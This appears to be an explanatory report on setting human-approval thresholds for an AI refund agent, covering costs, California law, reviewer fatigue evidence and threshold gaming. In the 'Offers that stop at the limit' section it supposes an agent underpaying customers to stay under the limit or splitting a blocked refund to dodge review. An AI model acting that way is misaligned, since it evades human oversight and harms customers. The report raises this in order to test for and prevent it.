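A queue that clears within a day or two meets all of these limits, but an unattended one may not. Approval requests on Stripe expire after 14 days, and a European refund could already be due by then. The British and American deadlines seem to start only when the firm has accepted the claim, so time in the approval queue may not count toward them. If the agent tells a customer "you are entitled to a refund" before an approver has reviewed the request, the British deadline could start early. It is safer for the agent to say that the firm has received the request and is reviewing it.

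### California's AB 1609

California's governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers living in California. The invented firm refunds about $7 million a year, so its revenue would exceed $500 million only if refunds were less than 1.5% of sales.

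GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires covered firms to let customers ask for a person during business hours. The firm must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

That clock starts when a customer asks to speak to a person. Holding a refund for approval doesn't start it, because the customer has asked for money and the firm has chosen to involve an employee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill, supports this reading by describing the bill's purpose as timely access to human customer service.

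A different clause could apply to an approval queue. Once a customer has been connected to a person, the firm must try not to keep them waiting more than 15 minutes at a time, and "cumulative hold or wait times or escalation queues" must not exceed an hour. If a representative agrees that a refund is due but needs a supervisor to approve it, the time the customer spends waiting on the line probably counts. The law doesn't define "escalation queues", and a prosecutor might argue that the hour also covers time spent waiting for approval before any person joined the chat. The official digest at the top of the bill uses the phrase "telephonic hold times", which suggests a narrower meaning.

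The penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and a firm meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply.

The law's larger effect on approval queues may be indirect. At T = $50, about 5% of customers who write during opening hours would wait more than 15 minutes for an approver to open their request, and some of them will ask for a person. Each customer who asks turns a $3 decision into a full conversation with a legal time limit. If the same employees handle approvals and conversations, they will have to take the conversations first, and other customers will wait longer for their refunds.

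## How approval workload can erase automation savings

Suppose the invented firm's staff used to handle all 10,000 of its monthly refunds at $6 each. The AI agent handles each one for $1.50, which saves $4.50 per refund, or $45,000 a month, before approval costs. Each approval costs $5, made up of $3 for the approver's time and $2 for the customer's wait. A refund that the agent prepares and a person approves costs $6.50, which is 50 cents more than when staff did the whole job. These figures are illustrative.

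### Net savings at each threshold

Automation also lets through some wrong refunds that staff would have refused. Assume that staff used to catch half of them, the same share that approvers catch now. The firm then loses nothing extra on refunds that an approver reviews. On refunds that the agent pays unchecked, it loses an extra 2% of their value, because 4% are wrong and a person would have caught half of those. The month's net savings are

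$45,000 − $5 × number of reviews − 2% × dollars paid unchecked

| T | Reviews | Cost of reviews and waiting | Extra wrong refunds | Net savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $50,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| $25 | 5,500 | $27,500 | $1,350 | $16,150 |
| $50 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $3,150 | $26,850 |
| $100 | 1,400 | $7,000 | $5,390 | $32,610 |
| $200 | 500 | $2,500 | $7,910 | $34,590 |
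| $500 | 100 | $500 | $10,310 | $34,190 |
| No approvals | 0 | $0 | $11,910 | $33,090 |

If approvers review every refund, the firm is $5,000 a month worse off than it was without an agent. The best threshold in the table is $200, but it saves only $1,500 more than paying every refund unchecked. A cautious threshold of $50 would leave the firm $7,740 a month worse off than a $200 threshold, and worse off than having no approvals at all.

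Savings barely change between thresholds of $200 and $500 because the break-even amount, $250, lies in that range. The 400 refunds in that range average $300, so a check prevents an average loss of $6 and costs $5. Checking all of them saves the firm a net $400 a month.

Below $200, the firm loses money on each review and has many more refunds to review. Reviewing the 900 refunds between $100 and $200 loses $2.20 each, for a total of $1,980. The 1,600 between $50 and $100 lose $3.60 each, for a total of $5,760, and the 2,500 between $25 and $50 lose $4.28 each, for a total of $10,700. A review can't lose more than the $5 it costs, so most of the steep drop in savings comes from the number of small refunds.

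A higher wrong-refund rate lowers the best threshold. If p is 8% instead of 4%, each unchecked dollar costs the firm an extra four cents, and the break-even amount falls to $125. The best threshold in the table is then $100, with net savings of $27,220, compared with $26,680 at $200 and $23,700 at $50. A firm that didn't notice p had doubled and kept T at $200 would give up only $540 a month in savings.

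The table includes the cost of approvers' time only while they are reviewing, which is appropriate if they have other work. If the firm employed two dedicated approvers for $14,400 a month, a $200 threshold would save $21,690, far less than having no approvals. The assumption about the wrong refunds staff used to catch matters less. If they had caught none, every figure in the last column would be $11,910 higher and the best threshold would be the same.

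### When a longer queue lowers the catch rate

The example so far assumes that approvers catch half of the wrong refunds regardless of workload. Suppose instead that the catch rate falls to 25% when T drops from $200 to $50 and the number of reviews grows from 500 to 3,000. Checking the 2,500 added refunds prevents $2,380 in losses, but losses on refunds above $200 rise by $2,000 because approvers check them less carefully. The firm spends another $12,500 on reviews and reduces its losses by only $380.

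Net savings at T = $50 drop from $26,850 to $22,470. If the catch rate fell below about 23%, the longer queue would prevent less total loss than the short one did.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that busy reviewers check less, but measurements of people who approve payments are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, had to assume how long an analyst takes (a median of six minutes) and what share of fraudulent payments analysts refuse (50% to 85%, depending on the type of fraud). It lists no public source for the review time and warns that every result about analyst capacity depends on these assumptions. The evidence on overload therefore comes from other kinds of work.

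### How people approve AI agents' actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that the users are careless. At the invented firm, perfect approvers would accept 96% of the refunds they review, and approvers who missed half of the wrong refunds but refused no valid ones would accept 98%.

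In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly all along.

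With a catch rate of 13.6%, the invented firm's break-even amount would be about $919, and having no approvals would beat every threshold in the table. Refund approvers may well do better than the testers did. Deciding on refunds is their job, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers' work, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic was also promoting an automated check as a replacement for the prompts, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. Claude Code users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it asks them to approve.

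Reviewers of AI-written code became more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest tenths of reviews.

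The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in the queue and then got less attention. They can't rule out that approvals rose because the agents, which were updated during the period, wrote better code. But the size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

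People don't necessarily check requests more closely when they see fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared two groups. One reviewed an agent's actions as they came up, and the other wrote policies that determined which actions required a prompt. When a prompt showed an action that overstepped what the agent should do, the first group approved it 40% of the time and the policy group 67%. The policies changed which actions people saw, so the gap doesn't show that having a policy made people less careful. It is still a reason for a refund team to remeasure its catch rate after raising T rather than assume that a shorter queue improved it.

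### Overload can also produce refusals

US patent examiners approve more when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. When that time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Patent owners were generally less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents were less likely to cite them, which suggests the extra patents were weaker.

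Bank staff may instead approve fewer requests as they tire. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers on requests to change loan terms. The officers decided an average of 46 requests a day and refused most of them. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m. Baer and Schnall attribute this drop to fatigue and estimate that it cost the bank about $509,000 in repayments in one month.

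Both results make sense if people under pressure choose the answer that takes less work. A patent examiner must grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, and finding one takes time. At the bank, refusal was the usual answer. In a refund queue, the AI agent has already recommended payment, and refusing probably means writing an explanation and dealing with a complaint. Overloaded approvers are therefore more likely to accept wrong refunds than to refuse valid ones, unless the firm makes them justify each acceptance.

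Some overloaded approvers may both rush their reviews and refuse more requests. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied about 146,000 loan applications at a Chinese bank where an algorithm assigned the work, so officers couldn't choose how busy they were. In the busiest tenth of workloads, officers spent 53% less time reviewing applicants of lower social and economic status than in the least busy tenth, and 38% less time on other applicants. The approval rate for the lower-status group was 45% lower, while the rate for the others didn't change significantly. The researchers had no repayment data, so they couldn't tell how many refusals were mistakes.

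A busy refund approver might similarly approve a long-standing customer's request with little scrutiny and refuse one from a new account. At T = $50, approvers see 2,880 valid refunds a month. If refusing a valid refund costs the firm $50, each extra percentage point of false refusals costs it $1,440 a month. The net-savings table does not include this cost.

Total workload may also matter less than repetition. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders in their patient-record software. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each extra reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell when more reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, and newly launched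 reminders didn't lose their effect over time. On this evidence, asking an approver about the same refund twice could do more harm than a long queue.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals become a formality, an agent has more freedom in practice than the firm's policy allows. It recommends tracking how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing approvers with harmless but incorrect proposals. A sudden drop in review time as the queue grows would be an early warning, because a firm can see it the same day, while reviewing the decisions again takes weeks.

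### The Alibaba experiment

The best field evidence on how human involvement affects an agent's savings comes from a randomized experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. About half of the workers supervised an AI agent on standardized questions and handled their other chats as usual. The rest handled every chat themselves.

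A monitoring program passed a chat to the worker if the question went beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in on their own. Workers took over 65% of the 11,069 chats the agent handled.

The table compares each group with similar chats that a worker handled from start to finish. The published changes in chat length treat coefficients from a regression of log duration as percentages. This is roughly accurate for small changes but exaggerates the largest saving. A coefficient of −0.646 means chats were 48% shorter, not 64.6%. The fourth column gives the converted figures.

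| Outcome | Chats | Length as published | Length converted | Rating, out of 5 | Repeat contacts within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |

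These figures allow a rough estimate of the escalation rate that would cancel the time saved. Based on the published percentages, an escalated chat is 20% longer on average, so the saving disappears when workers take over 76% of chats. Based on the converted figures, it disappears at 68%. The estimate assumes that all kinds of chat start out equally long, and it probably understates the saving. At the actual escalation rate of 65%, it predicts that chats would be 2% to 10% shorter, but the experiment measured a reduction of about 16% across all chats suitable for the agent. A reasonable guess is therefore that the time saving disappears when roughly three-quarters of chats are escalated.

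After-sales questions, the category most likely to include refunds, were already past that point. Based on the shares that Wang, Zhu and colleagues report, workers took over roughly 92% of the agent's about 1,370 after-sales chats. The agent dates from 2024, so a current one would probably need less help.

A chat can run longer and still take less of a worker's time. Taobao's workers had about three chats open at once, and a chat that the agent finished alone may have taken almost none of their attention. Even in technical escalations, workers handled only about 65% of the exchanges with the customer. But the labor saving didn't automatically reduce wages, because Alibaba paid workers for each of these chats whether or not the agent finished it.

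In the experiment, workers also took over escalated conversations completely. Approving a payment should take less time, so a refund system could probably send a larger share of its cases to people before losing its time saving. This advantage disappears if the wait makes the customer so angry that a person has to take over the conversation. Emotional escalations had the worst results, and workers put less effort into them, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. The researchers suggest that help often arrived too late and that workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

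In the experiment, workers who supervised the agent also switched away from their other conversations less often, and those chats became about 2% shorter and received slightly higher ratings. Across all chats, length fell by about 3%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. A firm that fills the freed time with approvals of $30 refunds could lose the gains in workers' other conversations.

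### What the agent costs

The $1.50 per refund has to cover more than the language model. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark also counts the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the controls on what it may do and the systems that find documents for it. Many firms buy these together from a vendor that charges for each completed case, so the price can depend on whether a person steps in.

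Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin over chat and email, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. An outcome can be a case that Fin resolves or a handoff to a person that the business using Fin has built into one of Fin's step-by-step procedures. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin hands over because the customer asked for a person or seemed frustrated, or because of an account-wide escalation rule.

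The bill can therefore depend on where a firm puts its refund limit. If the invented firm wrote a $50 limit into its refund procedure and had Fin hand larger refunds to staff, it would pay $2,970 a month in fees for 3,000 conversations that staff finish. If it used an account-wide escalation rule instead, it would pay no fees for those conversations. If Fin kept the conversation and staff only approved the payment, Intercom would charge the usual $0.99 once Fin resolved the case.

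Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, introduced new billing tiers on May 18, 2026. A conversation that a human agent completes no longer counts against the customer firm's paid allowance, and PYMNTS reports that Zendesk has stopped charging for such conversations.

Having staff take over a conversation usually costs more than having them approve the refund, even if the vendor charges no fee for handoffs. Suppose the invented firm's staff finish the 3,000 conversations above $50, at $6 each, instead of approving the payments at $3 each. Labor costs rise by $9,000 a month. Even if the full $1.50 per conversation were a vendor's fee and the vendor waived it, the firm would save only $4,500 in fees.

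The two vendors also bill differently when a customer stops replying. Sher writes that Intercom charges for a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, but removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom might therefore charge for a case in which the customer hears that a refund is awaiting approval and gives up. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model can't confirm that the agent solved the problem, the case doesn't count against the allowance. Under either system, a firm should check its bill against the refunds it paid or properly refused.

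Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that each case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centers to become more expensive, vendors to stop subsidizing prices to grow, and firms to give AI harder cases that use more computing. These reasons are plausible, but the announcement includes no calculation for the $3 figure.

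If the invented firm's agent cost $3, every figure in the net-savings table would fall by $15,000. The firm would still save $19,590 at T = $200, but only $1,150 at T = $25. The best threshold wouldn't change, because the firm pays for the agent whether or not a person reviews the refund. It would change only if the vendor's fee depended on whether a person was involved.

Cheap human labor reduces the savings in the same way. If offshore staff could handle a refund for $3 and the agent still cost $1.50, automation would save only $15,000 before approvals. At T = $50, reviews alone would use up all of it, and the extra wrong refunds would leave the firm $3,150 worse off. If the same staff also did the reviews at half the usual labor cost, the firm would instead save $1,350.

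Gartner also predicts that regulation will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028, as customers use their right to speak to a person. If 1,000 of the invented firm's customers now reach a person each month, a 30% increase would add 300 more, at a cost of about $1,800 a month. The employees who review refund approvals would also have to serve these customers.

A firm that compares vendors by price per resolution should add its own approval costs to each price. At T = $200, approvals raise the invented firm's average cost per refund from $1.50 to $1.75. At T = $50, they raise it to $3. Gartner expects AI alone to cost more than that by 2030.

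## How behavior changes around a fixed threshold

A known cutoff can change the refund requests themselves, which the calculations so far have taken as given. Someone who learns that the agent pays up to $200 without questions has a reason to ask for $195. Researchers have studied this response most closely in government purchasing, where stricter rules apply above a published dollar amount.

### Federal contracts just under the line

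A US federal official buying something below the "simplified acquisition threshold" can work from informal price quotes. Above it, the official usually has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals and then negotiate with the best bidders. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) studied what happened when the government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011.

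Before the change, contracts clustered just below $100,000 and dropped off sharply above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Afterward they clustered at $150,000, though 2011 had spikes at both amounts. Bunching was strong for electronic equipment and almost absent for food, probably because goods the public also buys qualify for the simpler procedure up to several million dollars.

To measure the effect, Carril estimated how many contracts of each size agencies would have signed if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. He sorted contracts into $1,000 bands and measured how the counts changed over time below $50,000 and above $300,000, where the threshold should matter little. He then used a smooth curve to fill in the range between.

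By this estimate, the higher threshold added 4,095 contracts and $526 million in spending a year, or 8.7% of spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. About a third of the extra contracts above $100,000 were ones that officials would otherwise have kept below that amount. The rest were purchases that agencies would not have made. When Carril applied the method to two periods in which the threshold didn't change, he found almost no effect.

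Officials could have produced the bunching by splitting large purchases into several small ones, which the rules forbid. Carril doubts that this was common. The bunching looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given supplier only once that year. If splitting had been common, a higher threshold should have reduced the number of contracts by making some splitting unnecessary, but the number rose.

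Contracts also performed better with less scrutiny. Once contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 qualified for the simpler procedure, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800 (32%), delays by 5.7 days (7%) and later modifications by 7.5%. The mix of contracts changed at the same time, so the procedure may not explain all of the improvement. Carril argues that any purchases the old rules had screened out were probably worse than average, in which case the true improvement would be larger.

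He then built a model in which some officials bargain in the government's interest and others overpay. Strict rules stop the overpaying but add an average of $12,800 in compliance costs per contract. In the version that best fits the data, officials act in the government's interest on 82% of contracts, and the best threshold is $295,000, compared with the $100,000 threshold in force during the years he used to fit the model. The break-even amount for a refund follows the same logic.

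Carril cautions that $295,000 (about $345,000 in 2019 dollars) lies well outside the $50,000 to $200,000 range he used to fit the model. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) later raised the actual threshold from $250,000 to $350,000 on October 1, 2025, to keep up with inflation.

The model also assumes that the share of officials who overpay stays the same wherever the threshold is set. Carril acknowledges that a higher threshold could make corruption more rewarding, and evidence from Chile suggests this concern is reasonable. Villalba Ortega (2026), in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking*, studied a loosening of the rules on direct purchases during the COVID-19 pandemic. Purchasing became much faster, and prices for small contracts held steady. But contracts bunched just below the limit for purchases without competition, and unit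 prices rose in larger contracts. The net loss was about $99 million.

### Sweden's break-even calculation

Molander (2014), in *Public Procurement in the European Union*, asked how large a Swedish public purchase should be before formal bidding is worth the trouble. He examined 126 purchases from 2007 and 2008 and compared the lowest bid with the price the buyer could expect from a supplier picked at random. Formal bidding saved an average of 25% in central government and 16.9% in one municipality.

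Molander put the added administrative cost at about €1,000, based on one town's breakdown of its simplest purchases. The town spent €2,000 administering each one, but half of that would have been necessary anyway, for instance to specify what it wanted. Dividing €1,000 by the average saving gives about €4,000 for central government and €6,000 for the municipality. Molander suggested a common threshold of about €5,000, though his abstract gives €5,000 to €6,000.

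He considers this threshold too low in practice, because formal bidding would still lose money on many individual purchases. The threshold would have to double for bidding to pay off two-thirds of the time, and nearly triple for it to pay off three-quarters of the time. This safety margin doesn't suit refunds. A check on a refund pays off only when it stops a wrong one, which happens in 2% of the invented firm's reviews, so no threshold would make most of the firm's individual checks worthwhile.

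A broader Swedish survey put the added cost at about €1,400, but Molander suspects that the agencies exaggerated because they knew their answers would help set a new threshold. Approvers who want a shorter queue may likewise overstate how long a review takes, which is another reason to time the reviews.

One of his cases also shows a benefit that his calculation leaves out. A university offered to run a management course for a town for €55,000. The town's procurement director insisted on advertising the contract, and the same university, the only bidder, then asked for €44,000. The possibility of competition lowered the price. The break-even formula for refunds similarly includes the wrong refunds that approvers refuse but leaves out the false claims that people never file because they expect someone to check them.

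### What carries over to refunds

Customers seeking refunds have some of the same incentives as these officials. If getting paid becomes suddenly harder at a certain amount, anyone who can choose the amount has a reason to stay below it.

But customers claiming refunds differ from officials awarding contracts. Officials know the threshold, buy year after year and can often adjust what they order. Most customers don't know about T, and someone returning a $230 lamp can't easily pretend that it cost $195. Carril's finding about performance also has no close equivalent, because nobody has to manage a refund for months after paying it. Molander warns against applying his amounts even to another country, since both costs and savings differ.

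Honest customers usually have little choice about the refund amount, because it depends on what they paid. A person inventing a claim can choose what to order and how much damage to report. Bunching just below the threshold could therefore be a stronger sign of fraud in refunds than in contracts, where Carril found that most officials acted in the government's interest.

Officials can keep a purchase under a threshold by reducing a contract's estimated value or by splitting the purchase into several contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish the two in more than 120,000 Colombian government contracts. Only splitting increases the number of contracts. Reducing the value was the main method at the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, and splitting seemed to matter more at the higher one. They attribute this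 to the effort of running another auction for each extra contract, which isn't worthwhile for small sums.

Customers can easily split a refund claim to stay under the approval threshold. With the threshold at $200, a customer who files a false $300 claim as three $100 claims gets all three paid without human review. Approvers would have refused a single $300 claim half the time, saving the firm an average of $150. Some splits aren't meant to avoid review. A customer whose three $100 chairs arrive broken may report them one at a time, or the software may issue a separate refund for each item.

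If many dishonest customers learn to stay under T, data from the approval queue will be misleading. Customer fraud accounts for 2.5 points of the invented firm's 4% wrong-refund rate. If all of those fraudulent claims moved below $200, the rate among the refunds that approvers see would fall to about 1.5%, and a break-even amount based on it would rise from $250 to about $650. A manager might conclude that the firm was checking too much and raise T to $650, allowing the same people to claim up to $650 at a time. Only an audit of refunds below T would reveal the mistake.

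No published study appears to have measured whether refund claims bunch just below an AI agent's approval limit, so a firm has to check its own records for this pattern.

### Offers that stop at the limit

The agent might also change its behavior around T. If a customer is owed $230 and is getting impatient, an agent instructed to resolve problems quickly could offer $200 now instead of $230 after a review. It has even more freedom with concessions. If its instructions allow credits of up to $200, it might treat $200 as a normal offer and give $190 to someone who would have been happy with $60. It could also respond to a blocked $300 refund by issuing three $100 refunds.

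All of this is conjecture, since there seem to be no published tests. The firm can test it by replaying the same few hundred conversations with the limit set at $200 and then at $300. If the agent's offers cluster just under $200 in the first run and just under $300 in the second, the limit is influencing them.

One remedy is not to tell the agent what T is, since a rule outside the model compares each refund with T anyway. But the agent then can't warn a customer in advance that a refund will need approval, and it may still infer T roughly from which requests the rule holds for approval.

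If an agent talks a customer who is owed $230 down to $200, the firm has underpaid the customer by $30, though this can look like a saving. Carril's model does count a contract that shrinks from $110,000 to $100,000 as a $10,000 saving for the government, but a supplier can refuse a price that is too low. The firm should compare the agent's offers with what its policy says customers are due.

### Totals that follow the customer

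The most direct remedy for splitting is to apply T to a customer's total refunds over a rolling period, including the new request. The table applies a $200 limit to 30-day totals for two of the invented firm's customers. One makes false $100 claims, and the other buys a lot of clothes and returns $60 worth in good condition every week.

| Day | False claim | 30-day total | Valid return | 30-day total |
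|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100, paid | $60 | $60, paid |
| 8 | $100 | $200, paid | $60 | $120, paid |
| 15 | $100 | $300, held | $60 | $180, paid |
| 22 | None | – | $60 | $240, held |
| 29 | None | – | $60 | $300, held |

The rule takes effect only after the firm has paid $200 in false claims. If approvers refuse the third claim half the time, the rule saves an average of $50, compared with $150 if the customer had submitted a single $300 claim. Approvers may refuse the third claim more often when they can see all three together, and refusing it could discourage a fourth.

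From day 22 on, every return the honest customer makes waits for approval, because her 30-day total never falls back to $200. If she is worth $1,000 to the firm, each wait costs it an expected $6 under the earlier assumptions, and each review costs another $3. Over a year, the waits and reviews for 49 returns would cost the firm about $440. The reviews would prevent only about $59 in losses, even if her returns were wrong as often as the average refund.

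Restarting the total whenever an approver accepts a refund would cut this to one review in four, or about $117 a year. A better fix is to leave out returns that the warehouse has opened and accepted, so that the total covers only unverified claims. A carrier's scan isn't enough, because it doesn't show what is in the box.

The firm can estimate whether the rule is worthwhile by running it on past refunds. If the additional refunds it would have held average $80, a $5 check that catches half of the wrong ones pays for itself only when at least one in eight is wrong. That is three times the firm's average rate, but refunds to people who make several unverified claims in a month may well be wrong that often.

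A patient fraudster can still claim $200 every 31 days, or $2,400 in a year. A 90-day period would limit this but would also catch more honest customers. Someone with several accounts can avoid the rule unless the seller also totals refunds by payment card and delivery address, but then roommates would share one limit. Stripe's rate conditions and caps on total payouts don't solve the problem, because neither adds up one customer's refunds.

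Applying the threshold to the order's price is simpler. If the three $100 claims are for one $300 order, all of them go to an approver, but so do small refunds on expensive orders. Applying the threshold to the total refunded on each order avoids this and still sends the third $100 claim to an approver. Neither method catches someone who spreads the claims across three separate orders.

### Hidden and random cutoffs

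The firm could also keep T secret. In *The fog of fraud*, a theoretical paper on insurance, Lang and Wambach (2013) note that earlier work favored announcing thorough audits, because a credible threat deters false claims. They show that uncertainty about detection can also deter people who dislike unknown odds more than known ones (ambiguity aversion). A refund team can use both ideas by telling customers that it reviews some claims without saying which.

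The threshold is hard to hide. If a $180 refund arrives in seconds and a $220 one takes until morning, the customer learns roughly where it is. Someone who files four claims, halving the range each time, could narrow a threshold between $0 and $800 to a $50 range. The firm could slow down every refund to conceal the difference, but then thousands of honest customers would wait unnecessarily. Secrecy also makes it harder for the agent to tell a customer how long a refund will take.

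Randomizing the cutoff makes it harder to exploit. Suppose the software picks a random cutoff T between $150 and $250 for each order. A $195 claim then has a 45% chance of going to an approver. This costs the hypothetical firm little, because amounts in that range are fairly close to its break-even amount. The software must keep the same cutoff for the whole order, or a customer could cancel a held claim and refile it until it avoided review. Claims of $150 or less still never go to an approver, so customers can still avoid review by splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

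Random checks below the threshold reach smaller claims, and card payments offer a precedent. A card terminal can approve small purchases without contacting the bank. PXP, a payments company, explains that the terminal compares each purchase with a "floor limit" and can also send one in every so many purchases for an online check. Verifone, which makes terminals, lets merchants set a target percentage for these random checks, a higher maximum percentage, and an amount below the floor limit for "biased random selection".

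Online card checks take seconds and need no staff, while the invented firm's reviews cost $5 each. Checking a random 10% of its refunds between $100 and $200 would cost $450 a month and prevent about $250 in losses, but would still miss three claims of exactly $100. Extending the checks down to $50 would give a 27% chance of reviewing at least one of the three, but would cost $1,250 a month and prevent only about $480 in losses. The checks would have to discourage roughly 8% of the wrong refunds in that range to cover the difference, and nobody has measured whether they would.

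### Testing for excess refunds just under T

A spike just below $200 proves little by itself, because shops price many things at $199 or $199.99. Carril found similar spikes in contract values at round numbers, even where no rule applied. Setting T at an unusual amount, such as $187, makes a suspicious cluster easier to spot.

The firm can also change T and see whether the cluster moves too. Suppose it pays 100 refunds a month between $180 and $200 when T is $200. After it raises T to $300, that count falls to 70, while refunds below $150 stay level and those just above $200 increase. About 30 of the original 100 were probably there because of the threshold. Chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. The firm should give customers time to notice the new threshold before it counts again, since federal contracts showed spikes at both the old and new thresholds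 during 2011.

Seasonal changes can confuse a before-and-after comparison. Ivars and Olave Cruz avoided this problem by comparing similar government offices that faced different thresholds at the same time. A firm can do better by randomly assigning customers to a threshold of $200 or $300. If only the $200 group has extra refunds just below $200, neither the holidays nor the price list can explain them.

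These tests find claims that people have reduced to fit under the threshold, but they can miss claims that people have split. A $300 claim split into three $100 claims adds nothing to the count between $180 and $200. To find splits, Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for contracts of the same type from the same buyer within seven days, with similar durations and values within 30% of each other. For refunds, the firm could look for claims by the same customer within a week, for similar amounts and with the same reason. A careful person can evade such a rule by using unequal amounts or waiting longer between claims, as Ivars and Olave Cruz acknowledge about their own.

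The matches will include honest customers, such as the one with the three broken chairs, so the firm should audit a sample of the refunds in any cluster before treating them as fraud. If 4% of the sampled refunds are wrong, the same rate as in the rest of the firm's refunds, the cluster is no reason to change T. If 20% are wrong, checking a $190 refund would cost $5 and prevent an average of $19 in losses.

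## Adjusting the threshold to risk, backlog and new evidence

A $60 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $6, and so does a $600 refund with a 1% chance. Under a flat $250 threshold, the agent pays the $60 refund immediately, but an approver reviews the $600 one. At the invented firm, whose figures are all illustrative, reviewing either refund would cost $5 and prevent $3 in losses, so the agent should pay both without review.

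### Risk-weighted review

The break-even formula uses the same wrong-refund rate, p, for every refund. If the firm can estimate p for each refund separately, it should ask for approval whenever

p × A > (c + d) / (s × v)

In the base case, the right side is $5 / 0.5, or $10. An approver would therefore review a $90 refund with a 15% chance of being wrong, since 15% of $90 is $13.50. The agent would pay a $400 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong without review, since 1% of $400 is $4. A flat $250 threshold would reverse both decisions, costing the firm $1.75 on the $90 refund and $3 on the $400 one.

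| Chance the refund is wrong | Review above |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 |
| 4% | $250 |
| 10% | $100 |
| 15% | $67 |
| 20% | $50 |

Banks can use the same kind of rule for money transfers. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bank should investigate a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds the fixed cost of investigating divided by the transfer amount. A €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so spending €10 on an investigation makes sense even though the transfer is probably legitimate. Unlike the break-even formula, this rule assumes that an investigation always stops the fraud.

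Amazon uses a related rule to decide which customer orders to investigate. The rule considers an order's price and probability of fraud, the cost of investigating, the profit margin, and a "friction" cost that applies only if the customer is honest (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026, *FraudFox*). With a 10% margin, it passes even very expensive orders unless the probability of fraud is above about 10%. *FraudFox* calls it "wrong" to simply multiply price by probability of fraud, because investigators would then delay nearly every expensive order, including honest ones.

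The rule has that floor because it assumes Amazon earns nothing on an honest order it investigates. A refund has no profit to lose, so the floor doesn't apply, but the friction cost does. The earlier delay cost of $6 for a customer worth $1,000 raises the $10 limit to $18. The firm would then pay that customer's $90 refund without a check, even at a 15% risk.

### Estimating the risk of each refund

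To estimate risk without a sophisticated score, the firm can group audited refunds by reason and use each group's wrong-refund rate. Suppose that, at every refund size, 80% of refunds are for goods the customer has sent back, and 1% of these are wrong. The other 20% are for goods the customer kept or never received, and 16% of these are wrong. The overall wrong-refund rate is still 4%.

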